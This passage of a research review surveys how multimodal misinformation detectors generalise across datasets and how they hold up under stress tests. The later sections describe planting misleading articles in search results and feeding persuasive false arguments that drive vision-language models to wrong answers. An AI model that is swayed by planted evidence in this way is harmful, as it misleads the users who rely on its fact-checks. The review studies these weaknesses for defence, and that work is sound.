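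Yan and colleagues tested whether training on several types of misinformation helps. They trained four versions of LLaVA on 60,000 examples each: one on false text and its truthful counterparts, one on altered pictures, one on out-of-context pairs, and one on a balanced mix of all three. The specialized versions generally did well on their own type and poorly on the others, while the mixed version did better across all types.

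The mixed and specialized versions had training sets of equal size, so the mixed version's advantage can't come from having more data. It had only about 20,000 examples of each type. Yan and colleagues take the result as proof that the tasks share reasoning skills. The result is consistent with this, but the mixed version had trained on every type in the test, while each specialized version had trained on just one. A stronger test would train a model on two types and test it on the third.

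In *CORE*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring transfer between types. They first taught small multimodal models to find conflicts in false news, using 14,000 examples from SAMM, a dataset of manipulated news. Each example lists two conflicting elements and whether each comes from the caption, the image or general knowledge. For a claim that Donald Trump won a football award, the conflicting elements are the award and his being president.

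They then gave the models a few labeled pairs from NewsCLIPpings and measured accuracy, in percent.

| Model | 100 pairs | 200 pairs | 500 pairs | 750 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMMER | 54.4 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.8 | 51.9 | 57.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B with CORE | 64.3 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 71.0 |

With 200 pairs, the earlier training on conflicts raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 18.8 points. The model with CORE hardly improved with more pairs, and it stayed well below the 83.1% that SNIFFER reached without web evidence, using about 71,000 pairs.

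The untuned models' scores in this study warrant some caution. Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, reached only 61.3% on NewsCLIPpings, about ten points less than Yan and colleagues got from the older and much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B. The gap is more likely due to differences in prompts or evidence than to a real decline between model generations. Comparing Qwen2.5-VL with and without CORE is more informative, since both results came from the same study and used the same numbers of labeled pairs.

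### A large study of simpler detectors

Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, examined transfer between three datasets with much simpler detectors. Each detector joins a frozen image model and a frozen text model to a standard classifier, such as logistic regression. They used five image models, five text models, three classifiers and three ways of combining the image and text information, which gives 225 combinations, or 675 trained detectors across the three datasets. They tested each detector on the dataset it was trained on and on the other two. Further tests with the image or text removed bring the total to 3,375 experiments.

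Besides MMFakeBench, the datasets were MiRAGeNews, which contains AI-generated news, and VLDBench, which pairs articles with images. The table gives average accuracy in percent for each combination of training and test data.

| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 76.6 | 57.8 | 57.4 |
| MiRAGeNews | 55.4 | 88.3 | 44.9 |
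| VLDBench | 48.7 | 51.4 | 63.9 |

Accuracy fell in every transfer, by between 6 and 37 points. Since 70% of the items in MMFakeBench are false, always answering "false" would be more accurate than either detector transferred to it.

Some of the loss comes from the threshold the detectors use to separate false items from true ones. AUROC does not depend on this threshold. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random false item as more suspicious than a random truthful one, so guessing scores 50%. Detectors trained on MiRAGeNews were only 55.4% accurate on MMFakeBench, but their AUROC was 69.3%. They could still rank the items to some extent, so a new threshold, set with a few labeled examples, might recover part of the lost accuracy. A new threshold would not help the same detectors on VLDBench, where their AUROC was 48.9%, no better than guessing.

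Better components recovered little of the performance lost on new datasets. On familiar data, the choice of image model changed average precision by about 7.5 points. On new datasets, SigLIP and CLIP were still the best image models but were almost tied, at 57.7% and 57.5%. The best way of combining image and text beat the others by less than a point.

One possible cause is that detectors learn to depend on whatever separates the classes in their own training data. Removing the image at test time lowered accuracy by 26.6 points on MiRAGeNews, but by 10.0 points on MMFakeBench. A detector that relies on signs of AI generation will have little evidence to use when the picture is authentic.

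Sharma and Patil did not test multimodal language models that answer in text, give their detectors web evidence, or use NewsCLIPpings, so their figures can't be applied directly to SNIFFER or TRUST-VL. But the problem extends beyond simple classifiers. *Probabilistic Concept Graph Reasoning for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2026) compares its own system with 13 others, including general multimodal models. Most of the 13 also did worse on MiRAGeNews, the unfamiliar dataset in that comparison.

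### Real posts on X

XFacta combines several of these changes because its posts are real and recent and its false posts are of several types. Xiao and colleagues used the 2,160 test posts to compare existing detectors with their own method, in which GPT-4o performs separate analyses. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Detector | Training data or model | All | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
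| Mocheg | MOCHEG | 51.7 | 57.6 | 45.5 |
| SENs | NewsCLIPpings | 52.6 | 58.4 | 46.7 |
| SNIFFER | NewsCLIPpings | 56.1 | 71.0 | 41.1 |
| HAMMER | DGM4 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| MMFakeBench's method | GPT-4o, prompted | 68.2 | 61.5 | 75.6 |
| LEMMA | GPT-4o, prompted | 77.3 | 63.9 | 90.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | GPT-4o, prompted | 88.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 |

All the detectors trained on a particular dataset did poorly. SNIFFER accepted 71.0% of real posts and 58.9% of false ones, so its verdict is weak evidence of whether a post is true. Its accuracy was more than 30 points lower than on NewsCLIPpings, whereas LEMMA's was only about four points below the 81% that Li and colleagues had measured for it on NewsCLIPpings.

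The score for MMFakeBench's method is too high because it leaves out 284 posts, about 13% of the test set, for which the method gave an ambiguous answer. If those posts count as errors, the method's accuracy is about 59%, not far above SNIFFER's.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that specialist detectors have severe problems generalizing. The scores support this, but the comparison is not entirely fair to SNIFFER because many of the false posts are of types it never trained on. In the development set, only 48 of the 120 false posts (40%) had an out-of-context image.

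A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the test set has the same share, and SNIFFER rejected the other false posts as often as it rejected real ones, which was 29.0% of the time. Its accuracy $f$ on false posts with an out-of-context image would then satisfy

$$0.4f + 0.6 \times 0.29 = 0.411,$$

which gives $f \approx 59\%$. On NewsCLIPpings, SNIFFER rejected 86.9% of false pairs. Unfamiliar types of falsehood therefore probably explain part of the drop but not all of it. They also can't explain why SNIFFER accepted only 71.0% of real posts, when it had accepted 91.8% of truthful pairs on NewsCLIPpings.

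Xiao and colleagues also don't say whether they gave SNIFFER visual entities and web text, which the original system used. Without them, SNIFFER would have had to judge posts about recent events from the picture and caption alone, while GPT-4o could search the web.

The underlying models also differ, and InstructBLIP is much weaker than GPT-4o. Qwen-VL-7B scored 65.0% with Xiao and colleagues' method, 8.9 points above SNIFFER and 23.8 below GPT-4o. The choice of model may therefore account for most of GPT-4o's lead over SNIFFER. To compare prompting with tuning directly, researchers would need to use the same model and the same evidence for both.

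Xiao and colleagues' method may also have an advantage because they chose its searches and reasoning steps by testing them on 240 other XFacta posts, whereas the other detectors had no such adjustment. They chose among a few general methods, so they are unlikely to have fitted it closely to those posts. But their choices may still suit XFacta particularly well, for example because large newsrooms wrote all its real posts.

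### New claims from Snopes

To check this, Xiao and colleagues collected 1,200 items that Snopes had examined between July 2024 and July 2025, half true and half false. Their method judged 89.2% of them correctly (85.5% of the true items and 93.0% of the false ones). Given a margin of error of about 1.8 points, this is about the same as its accuracy on XFacta, which is good evidence that they had not tuned the method too closely to posts from X.

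Memorization is unlikely to explain the result, since all the fact-checks are more recent than GPT-4o's training data. Leaked evidence is a more serious concern, because Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they excluded Snopes from their searches. If they didn't exclude it, the searches could have given GPT-4o the Snopes article containing the verdict.

Accuracy on these items without retrieved evidence is not reported, so it is unclear how much the search helped. Rerunning the test with only pages published before each claim would show how much of the 89.2% accuracy depends on later fact-checks.

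### Other news outlets

Training and testing on different outlets among the four in NewsCLIPpings is a smaller change, because the mismatched image-caption pairs are still made by automatic swaps. In *Learning Domain-Invariant Features for Out-of-Context News Detection*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used labeled pairs from some outlets or topics and unlabeled pairs from another. Their method, ConDA-TTA, is designed to learn features that work equally well on both.

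*Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea further. Its detector, VDT, uses the multimodal model BLIP-2 to turn each image-caption pair into a vector. A smaller network compresses this vector into a probability distribution described by a mean and a variance. Training makes the distributions for the old and new outlets more similar. It also requires a second network to reconstruct the original vectors, so that the compression doesn't discard too much information.

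The classifier receives the feature

$$F = \mu\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(\log \sigma^2)\big) = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

A larger variance means that the network is less certain about a feature, and the formula brings that feature closer to zero.

VDT continues to learn during testing, without seeing any correct labels. It labels pairs from the new outlet itself and trains on the ones it considers reliable. If $c$ is the classifier's confidence, VDT keeps a pair when

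$$2c - \sigma^2 > 0.9.$$

Training pushes the variance toward 1, and at that value the confidence must be above 95%.

In the main tests, Yang and colleagues trained on the two British outlets and tested on an American one, or the reverse. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows VDT's accuracy when trained on labeled pairs from all four outlets, including the test outlet.

| Test outlet | ConDA-TTA | VDT without learning during testing | VDT | VDT, labels from all outlets |
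|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 71.8 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 74.9 |
| The Guardian | 75.7 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| The Washington Post | 78.7 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| USA Today | 81.3 | 79.7 | 82.0 | 84.5 |

Learning during testing added between 1.0 and 3.1 points. Without the filter, VDT trained on all of its own labels and did worse on three of the four outlets than with no learning during testing, presumably because it was reinforcing its own mistakes. VDT leads the older ConDA-TTA by less than a point in every row, so it is at best a small improvement.

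The last column is more useful for judging transfer. Adding labeled pairs from the other outlets, including the test outlet, raised accuracy by only 1.6 to 2.6 points. Accuracy varied much more between test outlets, and pairs from the BBC were the hardest even when VDT had labels for them. A detector that has adapted to unlabeled examples therefore loses little accuracy when it moves between these newspapers.

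This makes it unlikely that a change of writing style or subject explains the much larger drops on VERITE and XFacta, though the four large English-language news organizations differ only modestly. The same swapping software also produced all the false pairs, so a shortcut could work equally well across outlets. The scores can't be compared directly with SNIFFER's because VDT uses no web evidence and was trained on a much larger version of NewsCLIPpings.

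### A Nepali dataset and its punctuation

Nearly all of these tests use English. *NepOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) introduced NepOOC, a dataset of 1,090 image-caption pairs, most of them in Nepali. Each of its 545 images has one truthful and one false caption. About 86% of the items come from fact-checking organizations.

The false captions cover more than the out-of-context images that the dataset's name suggests. About 55% describe events that never happened, and only about a fifth give the wrong time, place or identity.

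Khatiwada trained several detectors on part of the dataset and tested them on the rest. A text model given only the captions reached a macro-F1 of 94.65%, and the best model given both text and images reached 94.56%. Replacing the images with black ones or ones from other pairs changed at most one of the second model's 228 verdicts, so it had learned to make almost no use of the images.

The captions turned out to contain a very simple shortcut. In the truthful class, 97.8% end with a full stop or a danda, the vertical bar that ends a Nepali sentence. In the false class, only 10.8% do. A rule that accepts every caption with a final stop and rejects the others would therefore be right on

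$$\frac{97.8 + (100 - 10.8)}{2} = 93.5\%$$

of the items. Khatiwada copied most of the captions directly from fact-checks, where false claims probably tend to appear as short phrases and corrections as full sentences.

When Khatiwada removed all punctuation and retrained the models, their scores fell by about 21 points, to 73.9% for text alone and 72.6% for text with images. Some of the remaining signal may also come from the source articles. The truthful captions are usually longer, and 30.1% of them contain phrases such as "misleading" or "claim is false", compared with 16.3% of the false captions.

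Results on NepOOC also show that a detector can do well on a transfer test by relying on a shortcut. Khatiwada trained a simple classifier on punctuation and other style features, leaving out all items from one publisher, and tested it on those items. It scored 98.8% when the omitted publisher was nepalfactcheck.org and 96.3% when it was techpana.com. If a more complex detector had achieved these scores and no one had checked the punctuation, they would have looked like excellent generalization.

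The punctuation would be less of a problem in a test of SNIFFER, TRUST-VL or a prompted general model, because none of them has learned the pattern from this dataset. Khatiwada didn't test any of them, so their accuracy on Nepali posts is unknown. Before running such a test, researchers would need to remove the phrases that discuss whether a claim is true and replace the many images that are screenshots from fact-checkers with a verdict stamped on them.

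## Tests with rewritten news and misleading evidence

When a detector moves to a new dataset, the topics, writing style and kinds of falsehood often change together. A stress test deliberately changes one thing, such as the wording of a caption or the search results, and measures how the detector's verdicts change.

Accuracy may fall on altered items because they are harder for anyone to judge, or because the detector relied on style or on misleading search results. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to test the same items before and after the change and check that people can still judge the altered versions correctly.

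### DriftBench: the same news in new words and pictures

In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how detectors perform on news that generative AI has restyled. Their benchmark, DriftBench, contains 16,000 items, made up of 2,000 truthful and 2,000 out-of-context pairs from NewsCLIPpings and three altered versions of each pair.

For the truthful pairs, GPT-4o reworded the caption, an image model called FLUX.1 Redux produced a variation of the photograph, or both. In one case, volunteers who "fight to contain" an Australian bushfire became volunteers who "work to control" it. For the false pairs, the three versions were:

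- a variation of the mismatched photograph, with the caption unchanged;
- the original photograph with a false caption by GPT-4o;
- a false caption with a picture that a related model, FLUX.1, generated to match it.

Li and colleagues expected restyling to cause two kinds of error. In what they call model-level misperception drift, the model misreads the restyled picture or caption even though the meaning is the same. In evidence-level drift, the restyled item brings up different search results, which may be misleading or less relevant.

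The researchers tested three general models, which also received page titles from an image search, and three specialized systems. Three of the researchers had helped build one of the specialized systems, CMIE. The table shows the percentage of truthful items each detector accepted and the percentage of false items it rejected.

| Detector | Truthful, original | Truthful, reworded caption | Truthful, new image | False, original | False, new image | False, invented caption and image |
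|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 | 74.7 | 35.7 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 64.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.2 | 83.7 | 53.5 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 91.1 | 89.2 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 45.7 |
| CMIE | 93.6 | 93.7 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 72.1 | 23.1 |
| SNIFFER | 93.2 | 93.4 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 71.1 | 17.9 |
| LEMMA | 92.8 | 92.0 | 83.1 | 66.5 | 54.7 | 25.5 |

Rewording the captions of truthful items lowered acceptance by only 1.5 points on average. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), by contrast, text-only detectors of fake news did much worse on articles that a language model had restyled. The detectors in DriftBench could also compare the caption with a picture and search results.

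New images had a much larger effect, lowering the share of truthful items judged true by an average of 25 points. The study's headline result, an average F1 drop of 14.8 points, covers only the items with new images and unchanged captions. The general models became more likely to label any item false, while the specialized systems did worse on both truthful and false items.

### What the new images change

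The "truthful" label is doubtful for these items, so the results don't necessarily show that the detectors rely on the look of real photographs. A generated variation of the bushfire photograph doesn't show the volunteers who fought that fire, and a newsroom that printed it as a photograph would mislead its readers. A variation of a portrait may not show the same person.

Three students checked a sample and judged that 98.6% of the altered truthful items in it kept their original meaning. This result doesn't show whether each caption truthfully describes its new picture. GPT-4o-mini rejected 64% of the altered truthful items, and some of those rejections are defensible.

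The newly generated images also change the evidence. They have never appeared on the web, so an image search can't find the article that contained the original photograph. Detectors that benefited from that article would lose accuracy even if they interpreted the new images perfectly.

Let $A(i,e)$ be a detector's accuracy with image $i$ and evidence $e$, where 0 means the original and 1 the altered version. The total loss splits into two parts:

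$$A(0,0) - A(1,1) = \underbrace{A(0,0) - A(1,0)}_{\text{new image}} + \underbrace{A(1,0) - A(1,1)}_{\text{new evidence}}.$$

To separate the effect of the new image from that of the new search results, researchers would need $A(1,0)$, the accuracy with the new image and the original search results. Li and colleagues report only the two end points, where both are original or both are new. They also sorted the detectors' errors by hand, attributing more of the errors on truthful items to misperception and more of the errors on false items to the evidence. But a cause that seems plausible from reading a wrong answer may not be the real one. Accuracy also fell as the evidence differed more from the original, which suggests that the search results account for at least some of the loss.

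The last column of the table covers false items in which both the caption and the image were invented. The specialized systems caught only 18% to 26% of them. These items are not out-of-context pairs, because the image is designed to match the caption, so a system that looks for a mismatch has little to find.

*Seeing Through Deception* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness with generated images. In one test, GPT-4o detected 93.1% of the captions with major distortions but only 61.9% of the images with major distortions. Human annotators, who could compare each item with the original, agreed with the labels for 99.2% of the altered captions and 89.2% of the altered images. The images were somewhat harder for people too, but the difference was much larger for GPT-4o.

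### How the explanations changed

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the detectors' explanations from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including use of evidence and depth of reasoning. On restyled items, the general models' scores fell for use of evidence but stayed about the same for depth of reasoning. The specialized systems' scores fell for both.

Items with reworded captions tended to get better explanations, perhaps because language models work better with text that resembles their own output. But GPT-4o both reworded the captions and rated the explanations, so its biases may have affected the scores. It also rated each explanation separately, so the ratings don't directly show whether a detector gives the same reasons for two versions of one story.

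The study calls for detectors that can handle such changes but doesn't test a remedy.

### Misleading text among the search results

In another test, Li and colleagues kept the items with new images and added misleading text to the evidence for each one, which supported the false captions and disputed the truthful ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows the net share of correct verdicts each detector lost with the added text.

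| Detector | Original items | New image | New image, misleading text | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3 | 64.4 | 44.6 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 | 72.4 | 66.7 | 8 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 73.7 | 63.7 | 37.2 | 42 |
| CMIE | 90.9 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 8 |
| SNIFFER | 84.3 | 73.5 | 70.3 | 4 |
| LEMMA | 79.6 | 68.9 | 41.9 | 39 |

Comparing the third and fourth columns is a fair test of polluted evidence because both use the same images and captions. Three detectors fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. If the added text had only made their answers more random, their accuracy should have fallen toward 50% but not below it. The text must have led them to the wrong answer in many cases.

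Li and colleagues write that specialized systems such as CMIE and LEMMA hold up better because they filter evidence. That fits CMIE, which scores each page title for relevance, but LEMMA lost more points than any other detector. (The study's main text repeats the new-image results under the label "polluted", which hides this. The separate results are in its appendix.)

SNIFFER lost the least, probably because web text adds so little to its accuracy. A small drop in a test like this doesn't necessarily mean that a detector checks evidence carefully, because bad evidence does less harm to a detector that gains little from good evidence.

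### Separating bad evidence from hard questions

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) isolates the effect of misleading evidence most clearly, though it doesn't use images. Six OpenAI models answered 587 questions about four invented worlds by searching a total of 15,476 articles. Each model answered every question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with one prominent false article added to the search results. All the true articles remained available.

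When a false article was added, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The questions were still answerable, since people who used the same search tool on a sample of them scored 98% without the article and 93% with it. The models couldn't have remembered the answers from training because the worlds were fictional.

The models rarely looked further when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5 used its search and reading tools 6.45 times per question under normal conditions and 6.61 times with the false article. The models also stayed confident when they were wrong.

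The human sample was small and came from one world. In an invented world, a model also can't use a newspaper's reputation or earlier reporting from its training data, so the drop may be smaller for real news, particularly for events covered in that data. *ADMIT* (2025), a study of text fact-checking, found that planted passages were least effective on claims the model had already judged correctly, both with and without clean evidence, and more effective where its initial verdicts were uncertain. Breaking news would probably be the most vulnerable, because it postdates the model's training and few reliable reports exist yet.

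### How often would a search return such text?

The tests above always give the model misleading text. In practice, the risk also depends on how often a search returns such text, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Misleading evidence is plentiful. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A report by the British think tank Demos found that chatbots cited propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions, according to Euronews (July 2026). However, an audit by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots rarely cited Kremlin-linked sites and agreed with their false claims even less often. The researchers suspect that false claims appear mainly where good sources are missing.

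AI-generated text is more common now, but it isn't necessarily false. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search services 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection tool classified about 16% of the sources the services cited as AI-generated.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested what happens as the share of AI-written pages grows. When AI-written summaries of real pages made up two-thirds of the available pages, they took up about 80% of the top ten results, but the accuracy of the final answers stayed near 68%. Deliberately misleading pages took up only about 19% of the top results with a conventional ranking method, and accuracy fell by less than three points. Ranking with a language model kept out nearly all the misleading pages.

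These results suggest that ranking can filter out much of the misleading text before a detector reads it, but they come from tests with text questions. An image search ranks pages by whether they contain the picture, so a page that repeats a false caption under the same photograph would still be a perfect match.

Filtering the evidence is another defense. Dropping untrustworthy websites helped GPT-4o slightly on XFacta. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, developed a filter that discards retrieved sentences that fit poorly with the others. They tested it on text claims after contaminating the evidence used to train a fact-checker. The contamination had cut F1 by up to 46.9% in relative terms. The filter removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences and, on one of two datasets, recovered 73% to 80% of the lost performance.

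The same filter could harm a detector of out-of-context images. For the Lahore photograph, a combined search might return many pages about September 11 and one report of the 2013 fire. The report would fit poorly with the other results, even though it is the page that shows the caption is false.

### Persuasive text against a visible answer

Misleading text can also override what is plainly visible in a picture. In January 2026, Zhang, Ding and colleagues released ConText-VQA, a visual question answering test, in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* They gave 11 models 2,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures and kept the 920 that every model answered correctly, so later mistakes were unlikely to be due to the questions being too hard.

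For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote text arguing for a wrong answer. For example, if the highest bird in a picture was flying, the model might write an argument that it was sitting. The arguments took four forms: repetition, apparent logic, false expertise and emotional language.

After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. Apparent logic lowered it the most, to 43.5%, and emotional language the least, to 61.5%. Models that still answered correctly received up to three more messages, but the first message caused most of the drop in accuracy. The table gives average accuracy in percent for six of the models. The last column shows accuracy after one message when the instructions also told the model to examine the image carefully and answer from what the image showed.

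| Model | One message | Four messages | One message, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6 | 79.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 66.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4 | 56.6 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.3 | 18.3 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.3 | 12.0 | 22.9 |

Accuracy on ordinary questions poorly predicted how well a model resisted misleading arguments. Before filtering, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had answered 86.9% and 86.4% of the 2,000 questions correctly. Resistance also varied with the kind of argument. GPT-4o kept 79.6% of its answers against apparent logic but only 26.4% against repetition, which may reflect a tendency to defer to an insistent user more than a failure to rely on the image.

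The ConText-VQA results apply only partly to caption checking. The false text in that study comes from the user as a correction, whereas a detector's instructions present the caption as something to doubt. The pictures also contain the answer, which out-of-context photographs usually don't. A model that always trusted the image over text would ignore the news reports that identify such a photograph.

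The results apply most directly when a caption or search result contradicts something visible, such as the number of people in a photograph. Even then, models differ in which source they favor. *Words or Vision* (2025) found a "blind faith in text", especially in open models. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that several models favored the image, including InstructBLIP, the model underlying SNIFFER. Their internal activity still encoded whether the image and caption agreed, so these models can apparently give the wrong answer even when they detect a mismatch.

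In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) offer a way to reconcile such findings. They distinguish the strength of each source's evidence from the weight the model gives that source. A model may give images more weight and still follow the text if the picture is unclear and the text is emphatic. By this account, a blurry photograph with an emphatic false caption would be particularly difficult to judge.

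### Accurate posts that mislead together

Some misleading posts contain no mismatched image and caption for a detector to find. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two photographs, one of residents waiting and one of a rescue boat leaving. Both can be authentic and accurately captioned, but if nobody posts the evacuation that took place in between, together they suggest that the rescuers abandoned the residents.

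Hu and colleagues tested this with 544 false claims about events in 61 videos. For each claim, their software assembled a feed of 5 to 12 posts from authentic frames, with captions meant to describe the frames accurately. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then judged whether each claim was true.

The six proprietary models accepted the false claim 61.9% of the time on average, and the six open ones 68.7%. With frames sampled from across the whole video, both averages were below 10%. The claims were the same in both cases, so their difficulty can't explain the difference. A separate model checked whether the posts were accurate and whether they exerted undue influence on their own, and 92.7% of the feeds passed. Counting only acceptances from those feeds, the averages were still 56.9% and 63.3%.

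Claude Haiku 5.5 could not reliably tell 42 misleading feeds about sports training from ordinary ones when it checked the posts one at a time. Its AUROC was 50.9%, about the same as guessing, whether it saw single images or single image-caption pairs. This is expected, because each pair is truthful and a perfect detector of out-of-context images should accept it. When the model saw the whole sequence, its AUROC rose to 63.0%, but it still caught only nine of the 42 misleading feeds.

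Having another model review the verdicts helped more, but between 35.3% and 76.7% of the false claims were still accepted, depending on the models used. Accurate captions may offer some protection, since in a test on aerospace videos GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 63.7% of the false claims when given the full posts and 72.1% when given only the images.

Hu and colleagues told the models in these tests which claim to judge, an advantage that a fact-checking system would lack. A system monitoring an ordinary feed would first have to work out what the posts jointly suggest, then find an account of the whole event to compare that with.
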